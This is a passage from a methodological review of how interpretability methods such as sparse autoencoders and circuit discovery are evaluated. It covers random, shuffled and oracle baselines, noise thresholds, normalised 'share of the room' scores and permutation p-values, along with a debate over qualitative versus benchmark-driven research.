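The verdicts on sparse probing are uncertain in some respects. Chanin accepts a score if it tracks either MCC or F1, but with 16 latents, sparse probing for single features has a correlation of −0.22 with F1. Unlike MCC, F1 penalises latents that fire too often. The result of the negative control also depends on the data. When Chanin made all features fire 1.5 times as often, the correlation for features outside the dictionary rose from 0.23 to 0.73, probably because latents for related features indicated when they were present.

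### The same scores on a real network

Chanin also tested whether the scores rise as an SAE trains on activations from Gemma-2-2B. This test assumes that training improves an SAE, but it doesn't require a list of true features. It used four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens.

Most scores rose, but SCR and TPP fell at some settings. With 50 or more latents deleted, both fell for all four SAEs. With 10 deleted, TPP rose for all four, but SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Someone who ran SCR at its usual setting would have concluded that the BatchTopK SAEs were getting worse.

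Chanin recommends avoiding both scores. The case against SCR is very strong when many latents are deleted, because the results on artificial and real activations agree. It is weaker when only 10 are deleted. There, the correlation between SCR and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across three variants of the testbed, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

The random and shuffled controls also work on a real network. Chanin applied them to a published SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-2B, and tuned the random control to have as many latents fire as in the original.

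| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder doesn't change the first three scores, because they depend only on when the latents fire. These scores can't support any claim about an SAE's directions. The random SAE does worse on all six scores, though its 0.744 on sparse probing is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Chanin warns that a casual reader might mistake the random SAE for a weak but meaningful one.

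On RAVEL, the random SAE is too weak a baseline. It scores 0.29, presumably because an untrained SAE garbles the activation it should edit, while an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. The partly trained frozen dictionaries were much harder to beat. Beating a random baseline also doesn't show that a score can rank good SAEs. SCR separates the trained SAE from the random one very clearly, but it ranked the oracle twelfth on artificial activations.

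### How large a difference has to be

Most comparisons between SAEs concern much smaller gaps than these. To find out how small a gap one can trust, Chanin ran each test five times on a single SAE, changing only the random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least

$$t_{0.025,4}\,\sqrt2\,s\approx3.93\,s$$

for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The factor √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and the *t* value allows for having estimated *s* from only five runs.

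| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, "cause" part only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Standard sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Standard sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
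| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 |

In single runs, the headline gap of 0.03 between trained and frozen dictionaries on one-latent probing would be too small to detect. SAEBench later added a version with 113 datasets, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, that could detect a gap an eighth as large. For TPP with 50 deleted latents, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is nearly as large as the score itself.

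These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating a test, and retraining the SAE adds more. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and compared them on 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably separated the variants, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, each seed produced a different winner. Since new SAE designs often differ by about this much, a single run on most of these scores gives little evidence about which design is better.

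### Random circuits

Some testbeds plant a circuit instead of a list of features. A circuit is the set of network components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them that carry out a particular task. Circuit discovery methods try to find these circuits automatically.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) made this possible with a compiler that turns a short program, such as one for sorting or counting tokens, into the weights of a transformer, so the correct explanation of the network is known in advance. But most weights in a compiled network are zero, so it looks very different from a trained one.

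Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to implement known circuits. During training, they swapped activations between two inputs. The output had to change as the circuit predicts if the swapped component belonged to the planted circuit, and stay the same if it didn't. They mainly compared five discovery methods, and one called ACDC clearly outperformed another that selects whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Such a comparison can rank the methods without showing how far any of them is above chance.

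Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use trivial reference points in several places. For a network with a planted circuit, they score how well a method ranks the true connections above the others, on the scale where a random ranking gets 0.5. In a separate test of methods that look for variables inside activations, the baseline is the network's individual neurons, and SAE latents did no better. For ordinary networks, they measure how much of the network's behaviour a circuit *C* reproduces:

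$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where *m* measures the preference for the right answer, *N* is the whole network and ∅ is the empty circuit. An empty circuit gets 0 and the whole network gets 1.

One of their two summary scores is the area under *f* as the circuit grows from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. This score has a floor above zero. The last two sizes are 50% and 100%, and the calculation joins them with a straight line, so a method whose circuits reproduce nothing until they include the entire network would still get ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25.

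*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) has the most direct random baseline. It compares each of six published circuits, two of them compiled with Tracr, with 100 random circuits. The random circuits consist of random paths from the network's input to its output, which makes them a fairer baseline than scattered connections, which might not carry any signal. The two compiled circuits behaved as an ideal circuit should.

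A baseline of random circuits can't reveal patterns in where the designers put the real circuit. Sorting by variance recovered causal graphs because of this kind of pattern. Gupta and colleagues avoid one such pattern in most of their networks by assigning each planted attention head to a random head in the same layer. But in their network for indirect object identification, each part of the circuit takes up an entire layer. A guesser who knew this could mark whole layers and would do much better than one who picked heads at random.

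Even in a compiled model, the right set of connections for a circuit depends on how one disables the rest. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) therefore scores discovery methods on two Tracr programs against two "ground truth" circuits. If a component always outputs the same number, setting that output to zero can break the network, while replacing it with the component's output on another input changes nothing. The component belongs to the circuit under the first procedure but not the second, so a method can lose points just for using a different procedure from the one that defined the ground truth.

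## Which baselines should an interpretability testbed report, and how should scores be read against them?

Comparing a discovery method with random circuits tests whether it does better than an arbitrary choice of connections, but not whether its success depends on anything the network learned, because the method might find equally good circuits in an untrained network. Every other baseline also leaves something untested, so a testbed usually needs several. It also needs an oracle, a method that is given the planted answer, to show how high a score can go.

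### Six reference points

The table lists five baselines and the oracle. A result is good if the baseline scored well below the method, or if the oracle got the top score.

| Reference point | Claim it tests | What to match | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | The score is better than chance | How common each answer is, and how many guesses the method gets | Whether the method uses a shortcut |
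| Input-only predictor | Answering requires the network's activations | Training examples, tuning effort, strength of any language model involved | Whether a better predictor could answer from the text |
| Random-weights network | The score depends on what the network learned | Architecture, size of the weights, input texts, the whole analysis | Whether the network uses what the method found |
| Random dictionary | The score depends on learned directions | Number of latents (width), how many fire at once (sparsity), tuning effort | Whether the learned directions are the network's own features |
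| Shuffled labels | The score depends on a real pattern in the labels | Probe capacity, training settings, how common each label is | Whether the method uses a shortcut that shuffling also removed |
| Oracle | The right answer gets the top score | Scoring rule, and limits such as the number of latents | Whether the planted answer resembles anything in a real network |

Few claims need all six. Someone who claims only that a probe can read a property from the activations doesn't need a random dictionary. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), which covers models trained on brain recordings, runs its controls in order and drops a claim as soon as the claim fails one. Later controls may help explain the failure, but they can't reinstate the claim. This saves work and stops researchers from running controls until one gives the result they want.

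In OpenAI's original version, the auto-interpretability score is the correlation, over all the passages, between the real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) recommends reporting this score next to that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The score counts as evidence about the explanation only if it beats the rule's score and falls to that level or below when a shuffled explanation replaces the real one.

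A predictor that ignores the explanation can score surprisingly high. The test passages usually include some where the latent fires strongly and some chosen at random, so much of the variation in activation is between passages. Let η² be the share of the variance that lies between passages. A predictor that gives every token its passage's true average activation then has a correlation of exactly η with the real activations. If η² is 0.64, the correlation is 0.8, even though this predictor doesn't distinguish between tokens in the same passage. Only a score above 0.8 would then prove that the explanation helps to locate individual tokens.

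An oracle can also help test how a score responds to gradual corruption. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests a new score for explanations of ordinary classifiers. The paper's reference points range from a constant prediction to the classifier itself, and it also corrupts good explanations by increasing amounts. A sound score should fall steadily as the corruption grows, which is a stricter requirement than separating perfect explanations from useless ones.

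### What to keep the same

A baseline should differ from the method only in the factor it tests. If it differs in other ways, it may score badly for an irrelevant reason and make the method look better than it is.

If a random network's weights are too small or too large, its activations can shrink to almost nothing or grow very large. Drawing the weights with the trained network's mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did, makes this less likely. The researcher also has to repeat the whole analysis on the random network, including any search for the best layer. Comparing the best of 12 layers in the trained network with an average layer in the random one will show a difference even if training changed nothing.

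Parra (2026), in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, avoided this problem by deciding in advance to average over all 12 layers. The experiment measured how well the activations of small language models predict people's brain responses to sentences. On one dataset, the average correlation was 0.266 for models trained on computer code, 0.274 for networks with random weights, and 0.325 for models trained on English stories. Since the random networks did at least as well as the code models, the code models' score doesn't show that they share abstract structure with brains. Parra points out that the random networks' score is a reference for what training adds, not a chance level, since even a random network preserves a lot of information about its input.

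The obvious way to match random sets of features or connections to the real ones is by number of elements, but that isn't always enough. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares groups of features that share a concept with random groups that have the same number of features, the same spread over layers and the same conditions for being chosen, so only the concept differs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit beats all of its random sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random sets were scattered connections, and random paths would have been harder to beat.

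Shuffled labels can also be too weak a baseline. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) tests whether models of cell biology place a gene near the genes it regulates. Genes that are active in the same cells tend to be close together whether or not one regulates the other. The paper therefore groups pairs of genes with similar joint activity and similar numbers of connections, and shuffles the labels only within each group. Many results that looked convincing with ordinary shuffling disappeared under stricter controls like this one.

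Tuning effort is probably the hardest thing to match. Korznikov and colleagues gave the trained SAEs and the frozen ones identical settings, but this can still put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a learning rate that suits an ordinary SAE may not suit one with a frozen decoder. It would be fairer to give each method the same number of attempts to find good settings. The gains Brown and colleagues got by training their text-only model show how much such effort can matter.

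### The share of the available room

Once the baselines and the oracle have scores, a simple rule puts the method's score in context:

$$\text{share of the room}=\frac{\text{method}-\text{strongest baseline}}{\text{oracle}-\text{strongest baseline}} .$$

Suppose a method scores 0.80 on a testbed and 0.70 on a random-weights network, while an input-only predictor scores 0.74 and the oracle scores 0.95. The strongest baseline is 0.74, so the room for improvement is 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21. The method gains 0.06 over that baseline, or 29% of the possible improvement.

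The same method's share depends heavily on the baseline. With only the random-weights network as the baseline, it would be 0.10/0.25, or 40%. With only random guessing, at 0.50, it would be 0.30/0.45, or 67%. Only the 29% figure takes into account what one can work out from the text.

BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, already used a version of this formula. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes that version, which subtracts a low reference score and divides by the difference between the high and low reference scores. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) suggests using trivially simple algorithms for the low score and gold standards for the high one, but says this would be too laborious to do for every benchmark.

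On ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, the choice of low score can more than double an agent's result. The usual low score comes from a player trained without seeing the screen. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) also reports scores for a player that picks its actions at random. On new levels of the game CoinRun, a trained agent scored 0.14 on the usual scale and the random player scored −0.34. If the random player were the low score, the agent would cover (0.14 + 0.34)/(1 + 0.34), or 36%, of the range from the low score to the top score, instead of 14%. The 14% figure is more informative because a player that can't see the screen can still learn which actions tend to raise its score.

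### When the share misleads

The share becomes unreliable when the room between the strongest baseline and the oracle is small. In the example above, suppose the method's score and the strongest baseline's score each have a standard error of 0.01, and the oracle's score is exact. The 29% share then has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With the same standard errors but scores of 0.74 for the baseline, 0.75 for the method and 0.76 for the oracle, the share would be 50% with a standard error of about 56 points, which is too uncertain to be useful.

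*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tuning machine-learning models, uses a similar formula and limits each task's result to between −1 and 1. The limit prevents one task with a tiny room from dominating an average, but it doesn't make that task's result more accurate. It would be better to leave such tasks out, or at least report the size of the room next to the share.

The share also means something different when the baseline can learn. The soft-frozen decoder slightly beat the fully trained SAE on editing at layer 12, so using it as the strongest baseline would give the trained SAE a negative share. That wouldn't show that learning is useless, because the soft-frozen decoder learns too. For a claim about learned directions, the share should be calculated against the strongest baseline whose directions are fixed.

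An input-only predictor can also be trained, or it can be a language model that has already learned a great deal. If it scores 0.94 in the example where the oracle scores 0.95, no method can improve on it by much. Even a method that read the network perfectly would look barely better than one that guessed from the text, which would be a flaw in the testbed. Subtracting the predictor's score from the method's also hides cases where the two are right about different items. The remedy, as in conditional probing, is to measure how much the predictor improves when it also receives the method's output. *Would this change your answer?* scores interpretability tools this way.

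When a testbed reports several baselines, which one scores highest depends partly on chance. If five baselines are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.01, the highest score will on average be about 0.012 too high. "The strongest baseline" should therefore mean the kind of baseline with the best average score, not the highest-scoring of 100 random dictionaries.

Finally, the formula needs an oracle, which real networks lack. Mueller and colleagues found it hard to determine the best and worst possible circuit scores for a realistic network, which is partly why they added a network with a planted circuit. Researchers sometimes use the best score achieved so far instead, but then a method's share falls whenever another method beats that score, even though the first method hasn't changed. Without an oracle, it is safer to report the plain difference from the baseline, as Parra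 does. If the oracle doesn't get the top score, as happened with spurious correlation removal, the researcher should correct the metric before calculating anything from it.

### How many random runs?

The share describes the size of an advantage. Whether luck could explain that advantage is a separate question, which researchers can answer by running the random baseline many times and counting how often it does at least as well as the method:

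$$p=\frac{1+\text{random runs at least as good as the method}}{\text{random runs}+1}.$$

If the method is no better than the random baseline, its score is one more draw from the same distribution. With 19 random runs there are 20 scores, and the method is equally likely to hold any of the 20 ranks, so the probability that it comes first by luck is 1/20, or 0.05. With three random runs there are only four ranks, so even a method that beats all three by a huge margin can't get a p-value below 0.25.

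| Random runs | Smallest possible p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

People often divide the number of random runs that match or beat the method by the total number of random runs, without adding one to each. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this makes false positives more common. With three random runs, a useless method beats all of them a quarter of the time and would get p = 0. With 20 random runs and a threshold of 0.05, the true false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The error gets worse when researchers run many tests. In an example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 random shuffles for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them had any effect, and those p-values would still be zero after any correction for multiple tests.

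*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in physics experiments, and identifies a circuit of six attention heads. With all other heads switched off, the circuit scores 0.953 on the ranking scale where guessing gives 0.5. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well, so p = 9/201, or about 0.045.

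Counting standard deviations would understate how unusual the circuit's score is. The random sets average 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the circuit is only 0.67 standard deviations above the average. If the scores were normally distributed, about a quarter of random sets would score higher. Only 4% did, because some very low scores inflate the standard deviation. The rank test doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

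But even with a low p-value, hundreds of other sets of heads would probably do as well as the published circuit. The network has 16 heads, which makes 8,008 possible sets of six, and 4% of those is about 320. The paper acknowledges that the network seems redundant, and argues for this circuit partly from the clear roles of its heads.

Adding trained runs also lowers the smallest possible p-value, so the minimum of 0.25 applies only when there is a single trained run. Parra compared five models trained on English with three random-weights networks, and on two of the four benchmarks every trained model beat every random one. The three random networks can occupy 56 different sets of places in a ranking of eight, so this pattern has a probability of 1/56 if training makes no difference, or 0.036 after doubling to allow for a difference in either direction. However, Parra ran twelve comparisons,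 and a different test that corrected for this gave p = 0.145 for the same two results.

Searching over layers also increases the number of random runs needed. If a researcher tests each of 26 layers separately and applies the simplest correction, dividing the 0.05 threshold by 26, a layer can only reach significance with at least 519 random runs. Comparing the method's best layer with the best layer of each random run requires only 19.

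### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the rank test as part of a larger reform. The paper treats an explanation of a network as an estimate, calculated from a limited number of inputs and under certain assumptions. Researchers should therefore say what they are estimating, report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against specific alternatives. These could be a completely random network, a network with one block of layers randomised, one with randomly rotated activations, or a partly trained version, and each tests a different claim.

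Experiments in the paper show how much the choice of alternative can change a conclusion. They compared probes on trained networks with probes on 100 random ones:

| Probe | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (BERT) | Every layer is far above guessing | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech (BERT) | Every layer is far above the most common tag | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
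| Location of a named place (Pythia-160m) | Even the word vectors are far above guessing | The last layers are clearly better |

The film-review experiment can't distinguish what BERT learned from what any network with its architecture would preserve from its input, though BERT may still represent sentiment. The probes used the average activation over a whole text, which keeps a lot of information about which words the text contains, and a word such as "awful" reveals the sentiment. For the place names, the researchers used a harder control than a completely random network. They kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the later layers, and the trained network still beat it.

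The paper's best argument concerns a problem that no random baseline can detect. Suppose a network's input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal units, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only *A*, only *B*, or both reproduces the network's output perfectly. All three circuits would beat any random network, yet they are different explanations. Telling them apart requires intervening on the network, for example by setting *A* to 1 when *X* is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such intervention.

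In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, not only the one the method returned. The jet-tagging network had hundreds of good circuits, which suggests that this set can be very large.

One objection is that random baselines take too much compute. The paper replies that 20 random runs are enough for a p-value below 0.05, and that many controls require no retraining. This reply holds for probes, which take little compute to train, but it is less convincing for SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues needed 12 hours to train each SAE, so training one on each of 19 random networks would take about 228 hours.

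### A short checklist

Korznikov and colleagues make a much smaller recommendation, which is to compare each new SAE design with their three frozen baselines. Their checklist also specifies that the frozen decoder should use random directions that follow the spread of the real activations, and that the other two baselines should use completely random ones.

The main advantage of this checklist is that people might follow it. Three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 hours of computing at the same rate. If each of three trained SAEs beat all three frozen ones, a one-sided test would give a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05.

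The checklist covers only one row of the battery. It includes no random-weights network, so an SAE that mostly identifies single tokens could pass every step. It also includes no oracle, so it can't reveal a score that penalizes the right answer. Two of the three baselines have decoders that can learn, which makes a narrow gap hard to interpret. A baseline with a strictly frozen decoder and another with a strictly frozen encoder, each with well-chosen settings, would be easier to interpret for most claims.

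### Does exploratory research need fixed scores?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability is ready for scores. *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024) compares the field to biology at the time of the first microscopes. Early biologists discovered cells by looking, and counting white blood cells became possible only much later. A score is useful for deciding between a few well-understood hypotheses, but in a young field the right hypothesis may not be among them. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy would not have thought of nuclear reactions, however carefully they measured.

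Their strongest point is that precise measurement can't compensate for measuring the wrong thing. Error bars show how precisely a score was measured, but not whether it tracks the property of interest. In their own work, a change to SAE training looked promising on summary statistics until they examined the features. Chanin's audit later supported this worry by finding that the true features scored lower than those of trained SAEs on some standard metrics.

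Olah and Jermyn have a standard for qualitative results, which they call the signal of structure. They trust a pattern if it is far too complex to be noise and could only have come from the thing being studied. They accept that some saliency maps fail this standard, because the structure in the map may come from the image and not the network. Running the method on a network with random weights is one of the best ways to find out where the structure comes from. So their standard seems to require at least one of the baselines in the table.

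Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, has replied to them. Potts sympathises with the wish for free exploration but doubts that it helps new ideas. Without benchmarks, Potts argues, well-known groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. A benchmark gives people with unfashionable ideas a way to get a hearing. Potts also fears that a field can stay exploratory for too long, and cites linguistics, where Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program is still called a program after 30 years. Potts admits that benchmarks can also tempt people to keep refining old ideas, but they are easy to replace. AxBench took a few months and little money, so a rich laboratory could produce new benchmarks constantly.

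The history of AxBench gives some support to both sides. SAEs scored low on its concept detection task largely because of bad labels, which is the kind of mistake Olah and Jermyn warn about. But because the benchmark was public, Jørgensen and Hansen could identify the labels as a problem and show that better ones improved steering.

The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. Olah and Jermyn want quantitative research where it is appropriate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. A claim needs a baseline once it stops being exploratory. Saying that a latent looks interesting requires no p-value, but saying that one SAE finds the network's features better than another is a comparison, which needs a baseline even if the evidence consists of examples.

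Qualitative evidence can have baselines too. Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activate individual latents in trained SAEs and in SAEs with random weights, both applied to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 matched clearer concepts, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, so the two kinds were not always easy to tell apart. A stricter version would hide which SAE each set of images came from and ask people to guess. This would test whether the trained latents look more meaningful without requiring agreement on a metric for meaning.
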